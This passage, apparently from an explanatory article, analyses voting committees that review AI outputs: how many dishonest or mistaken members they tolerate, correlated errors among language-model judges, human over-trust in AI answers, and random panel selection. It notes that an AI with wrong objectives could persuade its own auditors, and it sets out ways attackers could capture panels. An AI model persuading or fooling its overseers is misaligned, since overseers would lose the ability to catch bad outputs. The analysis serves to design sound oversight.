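| Panel size | Dishonest share withstood, random seats | Dishonest share withstood, attack on correct voters |
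|---|---|---|
| 9 | none | none |
| 101 | 23% | 19% |
| 1,537 | 34% | 27% |
| Unlimited | 37.5% | 30% |

A panel of nine cannot meet the 1% target, because it makes the wrong decision 2% of the time even if everyone is honest. The paper therefore concludes that no single percentage of dishonest members is safe in every case. The share a panel can tolerate depends on how clear the case is, how large the panel is, how its members are selected and what the attacker can do.

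These formulas are mathematical results. The paper also reports simulations that check its statistical method on artificial data. In a pilot with language models, 40 runs each voted on 50 hand-picked cases. In 47 of the cases, a random panel of seven runs would have matched the majority of all 40 at least 99% of the time. When the researchers changed four of the 40 votes on each case in the most damaging direction, the number of cases meeting that standard fell to 44. They did not check whether the verdicts were true. Of 13 cases written to have no determinate answer, nine still produced a verdict stable enough to pass one of their tests.

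No people voted in the pilot, so it provides no estimate of *p* for human reviewers. The researchers work for GenLayer Labs, which develops the GenLayer network. That network uses voting panels of this kind, and the researchers took the panel sizes for their calculations from it. They disclose the connection and warn that their curves do not guarantee the security of any working network.

### Near-ties

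The formula gives a limit of zero at *p* = 0.5, which is roughly the accuracy of honest members when an output is so difficult that they can only guess. Suppose 100 honest members guess independently, and ten dishonest members, about 9% of the committee, all vote for approval. Approval wins a majority of the 110 votes if at least 46 honest members also vote for it, which happens about 82% of the time.

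A small dishonest bloc can often decide a close vote because random votes rarely produce a wide margin. In 100 coin tosses, the typical gap between heads and tails is about ten, and in *n* tosses it is about √*n*. If a large committee has *n* honest members who are each equally likely to vote either way, a bloc of √*n* dishonest members therefore wins about 84% of the time, and a bloc twice that size wins about 98%. Because √*n* grows more slowly than *n*, the share that an attacker needs shrinks as the committee grows. For an 84% chance of winning, an attacker needs about 100 colluders against 10,000 honest members (1% of their number) and about 1,000 against a million (0.1%).

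The same square root determines how often a single vote matters. According to *Designing Stable Elections* (Heilman, 2021), one voter among *n* has about a 0.8/√*n* chance of being able to change the result of a majority vote when everyone else votes at random. For a committee of 101, that is 8%.

The same effect can help a committee when a small group of its members is well informed. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) discusses the "miracle of aggregation", in which most voters guess but a fixed share always vote correctly. As the electorate grows, the guesses roughly cancel out and the informed group decides the result. A dishonest bloc of the same size would have just as much power if no informed group opposed it.

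Near-ties also make a reviewer's average accuracy misleading. Suppose honest reviewers always recognise the easy half of the bad outputs but have an accuracy of 0.6 on the difficult half, so their average is 0.8. With two dishonest members in a committee of nine, none of the easy bad outputs pass, but 58% of the difficult ones do. Overall, 29% pass, about twice the 14.8% in the table for a constant accuracy of 0.8. An attacker who can choose which output to push through will choose a difficult one, so the relevant limit is the 17% for *p* = 0.6 rather than the 37.5% for *p* = 0.8.

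### Would another voting rule resist better?

Heilman proves that majority rule is the most resistant to changed votes among rules under which each of two options wins in exactly half of all possible combinations of votes. When an odd number of people have voted and an adversary can then change *k* votes, majority rule has the fewest combinations in which he can alter the result.

Nine members can vote in 512 different ways. Changing one vote can reverse a majority decision only if the vote was 5–4, which happens in 252 of these combinations. If the nine members instead form three groups of three, with each group deciding by majority and the majority of groups winning, one changed vote can reverse the result in 360 combinations. This arrangement also lets four dishonest members approve an output if they hold two seats in each of two groups, whereas a simple majority requires five.

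The theorem also holds for other thresholds. Among rules that approve an output under the same number of vote combinations, a rule that counts every vote equally and applies a fixed threshold is the hardest to overturn. Replacing a plain count with a more elaborate scheme therefore gives an organisation no added protection of this kind.

This result, however, gives every combination of votes equal weight, as if each member voted by tossing a coin, and treats a reversal from no to yes as no worse than one from yes to no. It therefore does not show that a simple majority is the best threshold when honest members are usually right or when false approvals do more harm than false blocks.

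### Can honest members compensate by voting strategically?

The analysis so far assumes that honest members vote as they believe. If they know that dishonest colleagues are pushing for approval, they might do better by voting against it more often.

In 1996, the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer described the "swing voter's curse". A vote matters only when it changes the result, and in that case a poorly informed voter may be overturning the choice of people who know more. She can therefore do better by abstaining, even if voting is no burden to her. If partisans favor one side, some uninformed voters should vote for the other to cancel them out. These results come from a mathematical model of rational voters, not from observing how people behave.

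Suppose a committee of five has *q* = 3. Two dishonest members always approve, one honest member can tell whether the output is good, and the other two honest members cannot. If the two uninformed members guess, a bad output passes unless both vote no, so it passes 75% of the time. If they always vote no, they cancel the two dishonest votes and leave the decision to the informed member, who gets it right. Abstaining would not do this if the committee decided by a majority of those voting, because the two dishonest members would outvote the informed one.

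The uninformed members must know whether their dishonest colleagues want to approve bad outputs or block good ones. If the two dishonest members want to block good outputs and the uninformed members automatically vote no, every output gets four votes against it and the committee approves nothing.

Strategic reasoning can also go wrong when everyone is honest. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (Deng, Tao and Wang, 2024) gives an example that can be adapted to reviewers. Suppose each reviewer recognises 90% of good outputs but only 60% of bad ones. If the members of a large committee each vote according to their own assessment, the committee almost always makes the right decision. But one member may reason that her vote matters only if the others are evenly split, and that an even split is much more likely when the output is bad. Her best response is then to vote no whatever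 her own assessment. If all members reason this way, they reject every output.

Deng and colleagues mainly study a large group whose minority wants the opposite of what the majority wants. Nobody knows for certain which option serves which side, and the members of each side can coordinate. On an oversight committee, the minority would want bad outputs approved and good ones refused. They prove that majority voting can reliably serve the majority only if the majority holds more than 1/(2*M*) of the votes, where *M* is the fraction of the majority's members who will vote correctly under their best strategy, whether the output is good or bad.

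If honest members are equally accurate on good and bad outputs, *M* equals *p*. The dishonest share must then be below 1 − 1/(2*p*), as before, so strategic voting does not raise the limit. Above that limit, the model has no stable outcome, because if the dishonest minority always votes yes, the honest majority becomes stricter, and the minority can then switch to voting no.

Strategic voting does help when honest members make one kind of mistake more often than the other. In another of the paper's examples, applied to a committee, honest members recognise 75% of good outputs but only 50% of bad ones. If they simply vote according to their own judgment, they split evenly on every bad output, and even a small dishonest bloc can get it approved. Their best strategy is for each member to reject everything that looks bad and a random fifth of what looks good. Then 60% of honest members vote correctly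 on either kind of output, and the committee can tolerate up to 17% dishonest members.

Changing the threshold would work better in this case. If approval requires 60% of the votes and honest members vote on what they see, a large committee can tolerate up to 20% dishonest members. With a published threshold, members also don't each have to work out how often to vote against their own judgement. Deng and colleagues also prove that a mechanism other than majority voting sometimes works with a smaller honest majority, and that answering truthfully is a stable strategy under it.

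To use the random-fifth strategy, honest members have to know how often they and their colleagues misjudge each kind of output, and they have to trust one another to follow the same plan. A wrong estimate can lower the limit. Suppose the members actually recognise 75% of bad outputs and 75% of good ones. If they vote on what they see, a large committee can withstand a dishonest share of up to 33%. If they continue to reject a fifth of the outputs that look good, the limit is only 17%, because they reject too many good outputs.

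These accuracy rates may also fall while a committee is at work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), argues that long use of AI systems weakens the skills and vigilance people need to oversee them. It draws on automation research, including studies of people who accepted AI suggestions too readily, but does not measure the accuracy of review committees. If the argument is right, a committee that could at first tolerate three dishonest members may later tolerate fewer, even if nobody else has been corrupted.

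## When honest members err together or persuade one another

The false approval rates given so far assume that honest members make mistakes independently, but reviewers of the same output rarely do. They read the same text, open the same sources and often have the same training, so a forged document that fools one of them will probably fool others. A mistake that several honest members make for a common reason is a shared error. It has the same effect on the count as a bloc of extra dishonest votes, because an honest member's vote for a bad output counts as much as a bribed member's.

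### Counting shared errors as votes

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) studies committees of AI systems that approve changes to computer infrastructure. In its opening example, an operator asks to give a service account write access to a system it could previously only read. Every checker sees the same evidence, follows the voting rules and votes once. Enough of them approve the change for it to pass, even though it breaks a security boundary. "Honest" here means only that a checker followed the procedure. The paper's theorems don't depend on the voters being machines, so they apply to people too.

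Let *e* be the largest number of honest members who may approve the same bad output. Let *u* be the largest number who may fail to support a good one, whether they refuse it, abstain or miss the deadline. A bad output can then collect at most *f* + *e* votes, so it fails if

*q* ≥ *f* + *e* + 1.

A good output can count on *n* − *f* − *u* votes even if every dishonest member withholds his, so it passes if

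*q* ≤ *n* − *f* − *u*.

A threshold that meets both conditions exists only if

*n* ≥ 2*f* + *e* + *u* + 1.

The first two inequalities are theorems in He and Yu's paper, and the third follows from them. With *e* = *u* = 0, they give the counting limits for a committee whose honest members never err.

Suppose that *n* = 9 and *e* = *u* = 2. With two dishonest members, *q* must be at least 5 and at most 5, so only a simple majority works. With three, *q* would have to be at least 6 and at most 4, which is impossible. Without honest mistakes, the limit was four dishonest members.

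He and Yu add the condition from the hospital rota example, 2*q* − *n* > *f*, which rules out conflicting approvals. Neither *e* nor *u* appears in this condition, because a mistaken honest member still votes only once. If the committee of nine must also meet the condition, it can tolerate only one dishonest member, with *q* = 6. With a trusted public record, the limit returns to two.

### The same accuracy, a different *e*

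The value of *e* depends on how common mistakes are and how much they cluster. If seven honest members each wrongly approve 10% of bad outputs and err independently, the chance that more than two of them approve a given bad output is only 2.6%, so an organisation that accepts a 3% risk can set *e* = 2. If all seven instead wrongly approve the same tenth of bad outputs and reject the rest, each member is as accurate as before, but *e* is seven. With two dishonest colleagues, *q* would then have to be 10, which is impossible in a committee of nine.

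Adding members doesn't prevent errors that all honest members make for the same reason. He and Yu prove that the false approval rate is at least the probability of any common cause that makes enough honest members approve a bad output to reach the threshold. So if 5% of bad outputs contain a forgery that no honest member can recognise, a committee of 99 that requires unanimity still approves at least 5% of bad outputs, provided any dishonest members also vote yes.

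They also prove that no rule based only on who voted and how can guarantee a correct decision. Members could cast the same votes for a good output and for a bad one that looks identical, so the rule would give the same decision for both. A guarantee requires further information, such as a trusted automatic check, independently verified evidence or a reliable upper limit on *e*.

An organisation can estimate that limit by testing members on seeded items, outputs whose correct verdict it already knows, and counting how many members approve each bad one. He and Yu illustrate the calculation with invented numbers for committees of seven with one dishonest member. Seven copies of one AI model have *e* = 5 and *u* = 2, and no threshold works. A mixture of three model families has *e* = 2 and *u* = 1, and *q* = 5 works. They warn that a few hundred test cases cannot support a claim that errors occur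 only once in a million decisions. An attacker who chooses the cases can also look for ones where members are unusually likely to err together.

### Nine votes that count as two

A simpler measure uses the correlation between members' errors, ρ, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Averaging nine independent judgements cuts the variance of the error to a ninth, but averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. With an average correlation of ρ between pairs of members, *n* votes are worth about

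*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Statisticians call this the effective sample size. For nine votes and ρ = 0.45, it is 9/4.6, or about two. Recruiting more members with the same correlation can never raise it above 1/ρ, which is 2.2.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine language models from seven developers. In the main test, each model read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used 1,000 items that 100 people had already answered, and counted their most common answer as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Results were similar for a second set of sentences, a task about choosing the better explanation and a test of picking the better of two AI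 responses.

| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine correct | Best single model correct | Predicted for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing an explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing an AI response | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first set, all nine models were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Difficult items explain only part of this, since at least two-thirds of the shortfall remained on every task after Kohli allowed for how much people disagreed about each item. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

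Choosing models from different developers barely helped, since pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among more than 350 models. On one set of test results, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their designs and developers differed.

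The formula also applies to people, but these correlations may not. Kohli estimates that human panels have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, roughly twice as many as the models. That estimate comes from drawing ten answers per item at random from the pooled crowd answers, so it captures only the correlation that arises because some items mislead more people than others. Reviewers in one office may also share a manager, a handbook and a search engine, so their errors could be much more correlated.

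The number of effective votes also cannot replace *e* in the threshold formula, because committees with the same number can approve bad outputs at different rates. For example, two committees of nine honest members may both have *p* = 0.9 and an average correlation of 0.25, which gives each committee three effective votes. In the first, all nine members follow one shared judgement a quarter of the time and otherwise judge independently. The second consists of three independent groups of three, and members of a group always vote alike. By simple majority, the first committee approves 2.6% of bad outputs and the second approves 2.8%. If approval has to be unanimous, the first still approves 2.5%, but the second approves only 0.1%, because all three groups would have to err at once.

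A better way of combining the votes can sometimes recover part of the loss. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* proves that, in some cases, a rule that assumes independence keeps making mistakes however many judges there are, because it treats shared errors as strong evidence. In those cases, a rule that accounts for how the errors depend on one another becomes almost always right as judges are added. But that dependence is hard to learn. When Kohli weighted the models by the correlations between their errors, the weighting closed 21% of the gap to independent voting on one task but did worse than a simple majority on another. More stable methods never closed more than 11% of the gap.

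### When another reviewer adds anything

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, models each evaluator mathematically by the pairs of inputs that he or she can tell apart. A group can tell two inputs apart if at least one member can, so a new evaluator makes the group more discerning only if he or she can tell apart a pair that no existing member can.

Suppose five reviewers check AI-written summaries of medical scans but never see the scans. A summary that leaves out a tumour looks the same to them as an accurate summary of a healthy patient. A sixth reviewer might catch the omission if she opens the scan, but however clever she is, she can't catch it from the summary alone.

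The criterion concerns blind spots rather than slips. If some of the five reviewers occasionally misread a summary because they are tired, a sixth with the same information can still help outvote them. A reviewer who sees what the others miss has only one vote. If the other five approve the summary and *q* = 4, her refusal changes nothing unless she can convince some of them. Choosing members who notice different things therefore achieves little if the committee ignores a lone dissenter.

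### Checking can make people surer of a wrong answer

Experiments on people suggest that reviewing AI output produces this sort of common error. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers in the UK 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each of a question's two possible answers was to be right. They then saw the answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and learned that its answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate.

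The AI answered about 75% of the questions correctly. People who had checked its answers got about 73% or 74% right, so they would have done just as well by accepting every answer. On average, research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions the AI had written to help them check its answer, but the lists didn't help overall.

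The research was of some use, since people moved less towards the AI's wrong answers than towards its right ones. They were not specialists, and experts checking work in their own field may do better.

Recchia and colleagues did not combine the answers into committee votes, but they found that people's performance varied much more from question to question than from person to person. One would expect this if certain questions mislead most of the people who see them.

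They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had beaten both unaided people and the model alone. On the factual questions, much of the gain may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This can work well for one person. But if nine reviewers all defer to an AI that is right 75% of the time, the committee is also right 75% of the time, while a majority of nine independent reviewers with that accuracy would be right 95% of the time. And if the reviewers are judging the AI's own output, deferring to the AI means approving that output.

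### A persuasive output reaches everyone

An attacker who bribes reviewers has to corrupt them one at a time, but a single persuasive output can work on all of them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive AI systems can be in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had picked the topics and prepared for them, moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a chat on a neutral topic. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Across the first two experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

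The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to a debater's message length and writing speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. The claims did not have to be true, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

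When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does little to protect a committee that votes the same afternoon.

These were conversations about policy, where neither side is simply correct, and the AI had instructions to persuade. A reviewer who reads a finished document with a checklist may be harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI system with the wrong objectives could persuade the people who audit it, but they did not test this.

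If such an effect exists, it could matter more than a few bribes. In the earlier figures for a committee of nine, lowering everyone's accuracy from 0.9 to 0.6 raises false approvals more than twice as much as adding three dishonest members does. The result about message length also suggests limiting how much text an AI may submit in support of its own output, which would be an easy precaution. Nobody in these experiments was reviewing anything, though, so an organisation would have to test whether such a limit helps its reviewers.

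### When a minority can move the rest

When members talk to one another, a dishonest member can influence other votes besides casting his own. The best-known experiments on determined minorities concern social conventions. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) let groups settle on a shared convention, then had confederates, people secretly working for the researchers, push an alternative. Everyone in a group could interact with everyone else, and the researchers varied the share of confederates. Once the minority reached a critical size, it consistently overturned the established convention.

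That size was about 25% of the group, but it is not fixed. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) reports that mathematical models give sizes from 10% to 40%, depending on how committed the minority is. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports a wider range, from 3.5% to 40%, across theoretical and observational work.

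Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language models, usually in populations of 24. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose a name, and both gained points if the names matched. Each agent could see only its own last five rounds. After the whole population had settled on one name, the researchers added agents that always used another. The share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the population had settled on. The 2% figure must come from a larger population, since 2% of 24 is less than one agent. Some names were harder to dislodge than others, even when individual agents had shown no initial preference between them.

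The spread is a reason not to treat 25% as a safety limit. Language models are also doubtful stand-ins for people. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites recent assessments that find the models' behaviour in social simulations inconsistent and biased.

A more basic problem with applying either experiment to oversight is that the players were rewarded for matching their partners and no name was better than another, so it made sense to give way to a stubborn minority. A reviewer should care whether the output is good, and evidence can give her a reason to hold out. The results come closest to a committee that pays or promotes members for agreeing with their colleagues, where a stubborn quarter could change what the others find it profitable to say. Limited contact between members, rival minorities and active resistance can all hold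 a committed minority back, according to Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* (2018).

The threshold formula shows what persuasion inside a committee would cost. Suppose each dishonest member can bring *k* honest members over to his side, and honest members make no other mistakes. Then *e* and *u* both equal *kf*, and the condition becomes

*n* ≥ 2*f*(1 + *k*) + 1.

A committee of nine can tolerate four dishonest members if they persuade nobody, two if each persuades one honest colleague, and one if each persuades two or three.

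### Voting before the discussion

A committee could avoid this by having members vote privately and never talk. But it would lose the main benefit of discussion, which is that a member who has noticed a flaw can show it to the rest.

Both effects can be very large. The earlier committee of nine, with *q* = 5, two dishonest members and *p* = 0.8, approves 14.8% of bad outputs without any discussion. If its members talk first, and anyone who spots the flaw can prove it to every honest colleague, a bad output passes only when all seven honest members miss the flaw, which happens about once in 78,000 cases. If instead nobody can prove anything, and the dishonest pair can always talk one honest opponent into approving, two honest mistakes are enough instead of three, and the committee approves 42% of bad outputs.

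Whether discussion helps depends on how easily members can check what they hear. Members can confirm in a minute that a sum is wrong or a quotation isn't in the source, so discussion should help with those errors. Proving that a summary is misleading is much harder. The results of Recchia and colleagues and Hackenburg and colleagues are discouraging here, because people often failed to notice that a confident claim was false even when they had time to look it up.

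A committee can keep some of the benefit by voting twice. Members vote privately, discuss the output, and vote again, and the output takes effect only if it gets *q* approvals both times. Discussion can therefore block an output that passed the first vote, but can't approve one that failed it. For the committee above, this means false approvals can't exceed 14.8%, however persuasive the dishonest members are. Voting twice also causes more false blocks, because dishonest members can talk their colleagues out of approving a good output, and an honest member who wrongly refused one in the first vote can't change that vote after the discussion.

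The private vote does not protect members from a persuasive output, because they have all read it before voting. But it lets an organisation test whether discussion helps its reviewers. The organisation can run seeded items through both votes and count how often honest members move towards the correct verdict and how often they move away from it.

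## Drawing the committee from a pool

The calculations so far took the number of dishonest members, *f*, as given. An organisation that picks its reviewers by lot can't know *f* in advance, because it depends on the draw. At best it has an estimate of α, which here means the dishonest share of the pool.

### The chance of a dishonest majority

Suppose each seat goes to a dishonest person with probability α, independently of the other seats. The chance that a committee of *n* has at least *q* dishonest members, enough to approve anything they like, is then the sum of

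C(*n*, *k*) αᵏ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

for every *k* from *q* to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*. This is the binomial formula. For a committee of three with α = 0.2, the chance of exactly two dishonest members is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8, or 9.6%, and the chance of three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. So 10.4% of such committees have a dishonest majority.

| Dishonest share of the pool | 3 members | 9 members | 21 members |
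|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.09% | 0.0001% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| One third | 25.9% | 14.5% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 73.3% | 82.6% |

A larger committee is less likely to be captured if most of the pool is honest, and more likely if most of it is dishonest. This is Condorcet's theorem again, with honesty in place of accuracy.

The binomial formula assumes that the mix of people in the pool stays the same from one seat to the next. In a small pool it doesn't, because every dishonest person who gets a seat leaves fewer behind. If the pool has *N* people and *D* of them are dishonest, the exact chance is the sum of

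C(*D*, *k*) × C(*N* − *D*, *n* − *k*) / C(*N*, *n*)

over the same values of *k*. This is the hypergeometric formula. For a committee of nine and a pool of 1,000 with 200 dishonest people, it gives 1.9%, so the binomial figure of 2.0% is close enough. With six dishonest people in a pool of 30, the dishonest share is still 20%, but the chance of a dishonest majority is only 0.5%. In a pool of 20 with four dishonest people it is zero, since there aren't five of them to fill the seats.

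Raising the threshold involves the same trade-off as before. With nine members and α = 0.2, raising *q* from 5 to 7 cuts the chance that dishonest members can approve an output alone from 2.0% to 0.03%. But three dishonest members can then block an output, and 26% of committees have at least three.

These figures also leave out mistakes by honest members. With *q* = 5, if each honest member independently judges correctly 80% of the time, a committee of nine from the same pool approves about 19% of bad outputs, compared with 2.0% from capture alone.

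### When the draw is not really random

Both formulas assume that nobody can influence who gets a seat, so neither applies to Community Notes, where raters choose which notes to rate.

A fair lottery can also produce a skewed committee if people may decline to serve. Suppose 20% of the pool is dishonest, half of the honest people who are asked decline, and all of the dishonest people accept. One third of those who accept are then dishonest, which raises a nine-member committee's chance of capture from 2.0% to 14.5%.

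Whoever runs the lottery could also repeat it in secret until a favourable committee comes up. If each draw has a 2.0% chance of producing a dishonest majority, about 35 draws give an even chance of getting at least one.

Some computer networks avoid this with a verifiable random function, which Granström and Olsson (2026) describe in *The Power of Random Choice*. Each participant applies the function to a shared input and their own secret key. The output determines whether that participant is on the committee, and comes with a proof anyone can check. Nobody else can work out who the members are until they vote, so an attacker can't target them between the draw and the vote. In *Consensus via Anonymous Committees*, Forsberg and Arasan (2026) add that participants must not be able to improve their chances by choosing a favourable key. Human organisations could get some of the same protection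 by drawing names in front of witnesses and recording every draw.

### A standing committee or fresh panels

An organisation that has to judge 1,000 outputs can draw one committee of nine for all of them or a new panel of nine for each. With α = 0.2, a dishonest majority decides an average of about 20 outputs under either method. With new panels, the number will nearly always be around 20, and the chance that it is zero is only a few in a billion. With one committee, there is a 98% chance that a dishonest majority decides none of the outputs and a 2% chance that it decides all 1,000.

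If a single bad output could cause a catastrophe, the standing committee is safer on these numbers, because it has a 98% chance of making all 1,000 decisions without being captured. If each bad output does a little harm that the organisation can correct later, 20 captured panels are probably better than a small risk of losing control of every decision. Drawing a new committee every month falls in between. Over a year, there is a 21% chance of at least one captured month, and each captured month would affect about 83 decisions.

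An adaptive attacker may have months to approach a standing committee but only an hour to approach a fresh panel. However, if a refused output can go to a new panel, someone can keep resubmitting the same bad output, and after about 35 attempts he has an even chance of having met a captured panel. An organisation can prevent this by treating a refusal as final or by sending any revised output back to the panel that refused it.

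Making every fresh panel safe requires larger panels. With α = 0.2, panels of 41 members keep the chance that at least one of 1,000 panels is captured below 1%. Staying below 1% for a million panels takes 71 members each, only 30 more, because the chance of capture shrinks roughly exponentially as a panel grows.

Computer scientists face this choice when they divide a large network into small groups that each do part of the work. Earlier designs required an honest majority in every group, so group size had to grow with the logarithm of the number of participants. *Tiny Groups Tackle Byzantine Adversaries* (Jaiyeola, Patron and colleagues, 2017) proves that groups can be far smaller, growing only with the logarithm of that logarithm, if the network can accept a small and shrinking fraction of bad groups. The theorem requires the attacker's share to be small enough, and the paper does not try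 to find the largest share that would work.

They also cite a simulation that shows how hard the older goal can be to meet when participants keep joining and leaving. In a network of 8,192 participants, groups of 64 all kept an honest majority through 100,000 arrivals and departures, but only when no more than about 0.2% of participants were dishonest. Suggested improvements to the method raised that limit to about 7%. Dishonest participants in such a network can leave and rejoin in the hope of landing in a better group, so the probabilities for a single random draw don't apply. A company that lets reviewers swap panels would have the same problem.

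### Checking a random sample of the votes

When a committee has hundreds of members, checking every vote may be wasteful. Granström and Olsson calculate how many votes are enough in a computer network where 30% of participants are dishonest. They allow a failure chance of at most 2⁻¹²⁸, which is extremely strict. Their method requires 74 votes from a committee averaging 249 members, compared with 481 votes from a committee averaging 828 under an earlier method.

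The 74 votes are a random sample of all the votes cast, and a false result gets through only if every vote in the sample is dishonest. If 30% of the votes cast are dishonest, the chance of that is about 0.3⁷⁴, or roughly 2⁻¹²⁸. The size of the pool hardly matters, so 74 votes are enough for 10,000 participants or a billion. If the sample must instead have an honest majority, the number rises to 984 for a pool of a billion.

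But requiring all the votes in a sample to agree makes blocking easy. If a human organisation drew nine reviewers from a pool with the same dishonest share and required all nine to approve, only about 0.002% of panels would be entirely dishonest, but 96% would include at least one dishonest reviewer, who could block any approval. Granström and Olsson concentrate on preventing false results because they consider these more serious than temporary stalls.

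The 74 votes also have to be a random sample of all the votes. A committee of 249 has about 75 dishonest members on average, so a corrupt server that passed on only their votes could fill the whole sample about half the time. Granström and Olsson considered making each recipient wait for a minimum number of votes before sampling. In their example, the minimum would have to be 286, which is more than the average committee has. They conclude that designers of a workable system have to choose the minimum together with the committee size and the number of votes checked. These results are calculations that nobody has yet tested in a working network.

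Human committees can have the same problem even without a corrupt server. If an organisation sends an output to 20 reviewers and uses the first five replies, those five aren't a random sample. Dishonest reviewers who are waiting for that output can answer within a minute, while the honest ones are still reading.

Any of these guarantees can weaken quickly if α is higher than expected. Forsberg and Arasan calculated how committees perform when the dishonest share is larger than they were designed for. In one case, a network designed for 30% still had a failure chance of only 2⁻⁸⁰ when the real share was almost 37%. In another, a network designed for 20% dishonest and 20% inactive participants failed almost every time at 26% dishonest. That protocol works only if fewer than a third of the active participants are dishonest, which is 26.7% of the whole network when a fifth of it is inactive.

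Large committees are especially sensitive to such errors. With α = 0.2, a committee of 51 has less than a one in a million chance of a dishonest majority. If the true share is 30%, the chance is about 0.14%, more than a thousand times as high. For a committee of nine, the same error raises the chance only fivefold, from 2.0% to 9.9%. The larger committee is much safer in both cases, but an organisation that relied on the one in a million figure would greatly underestimate its risk if the true share were 30%.

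### Reserving seats and excluding people

Organisations rarely draw reviewers from a single pool. They may require people from several departments, or at least one lawyer. Such rules can make the committee harder or easier to capture, depending on which groups the dishonest people belong to.

Suppose a pool has three equally large departments, and 20% of the pool is dishonest. If all the dishonest people work in one department, they make up 60% of it. A committee of nine drawn at random from the whole pool has a 2.0% chance of a dishonest majority. Drawing three members at random from each department (stratified sampling) reduces this to zero, because the department with the dishonest people fills only three of the nine seats. If the dishonest people are spread evenly across the departments, the chance stays at 2.0% with stratified sampling.

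Reserved seats are more dangerous when few people are eligible for them. Suppose a pool of 1,000 includes 20 specialists, and the rules reserve five of the committee's nine seats for them. An attacker who corrupts ten specialists has a 1.6% chance of getting all five reserved seats, which is a majority. In an ordinary draw from the same pool, he would have to corrupt almost 200 people for a similar chance of a majority. The organisation may still need specialists, because reviewers who can't understand an output are easy to fool. But it could reserve only two seats for them, or recruit more specialists into the pool.

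Excluding people with a conflict of interest can greatly reduce the chance of capture if the conflict is what makes them dishonest. Suppose 200 people in a pool of 1,000 are dishonest, and 100 people in the pool have a financial stake in the outputs, of whom 80 are dishonest. Excluding all 100 lowers the dishonest share to 13.3%, and the chance of capture for a committee of nine drops from 2.0% to 0.3%. But the organisation has to find the conflicts itself. If it relies on people to declare them, the 20 honest ones may step aside while the 80 dishonest ones say nothing, which would slightly raise the dishonest share.

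A right to challenge reviewers can backfire in a similar way. If the attacker gets 200 honest people removed from the original pool on flimsy grounds, the dishonest share rises to 25% and the chance of capture rises to 4.9%.

### Three groups that must all agree

An organisation can require approval from every group, as well as giving each group seats. Suppose a committee of nine has three engineers, three lawyers and three doctors, and an output needs two approvals from each profession. That is six approvals in total, so the natural comparison is a plain threshold of *q* = 6.

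Dishonest members need six votes to approve a bad output under either rule. Any six are enough under the plain threshold, but the group rule requires two from each profession. Only 27 of the 84 ways to choose six of the nine members meet that requirement.

Requiring two approvals from each profession makes it easier for dishonest members to block a decision. Under a plain threshold of six approvals, blocking takes four dishonest members, but with this requirement two are enough if they belong to the same profession, because only one other member of that profession can approve. If two of the nine members are dishonest and chance decides which two, there is a one-in-four chance that they can block.

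| Rule | Dishonest members needed to approve | Dishonest members needed to block | Chance they can approve, α = 0.2 | Chance they can block, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any six of nine | 6 | 4 | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| Two from each group of three | 6, two in each group | 2, in the same group | 0.1% | 28% |

The last two columns assume that every profession has the same share of dishonest people. If all the dishonest people belong to one profession and make up 60% of it, then under the group rule they can never approve an output alone, but they can block one 65% of the time. So a group rule suits decisions where a false approval would do much more harm than a delay. Community Notes similarly favours support from raters who usually disagree with each other.

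### Using what is known about each member

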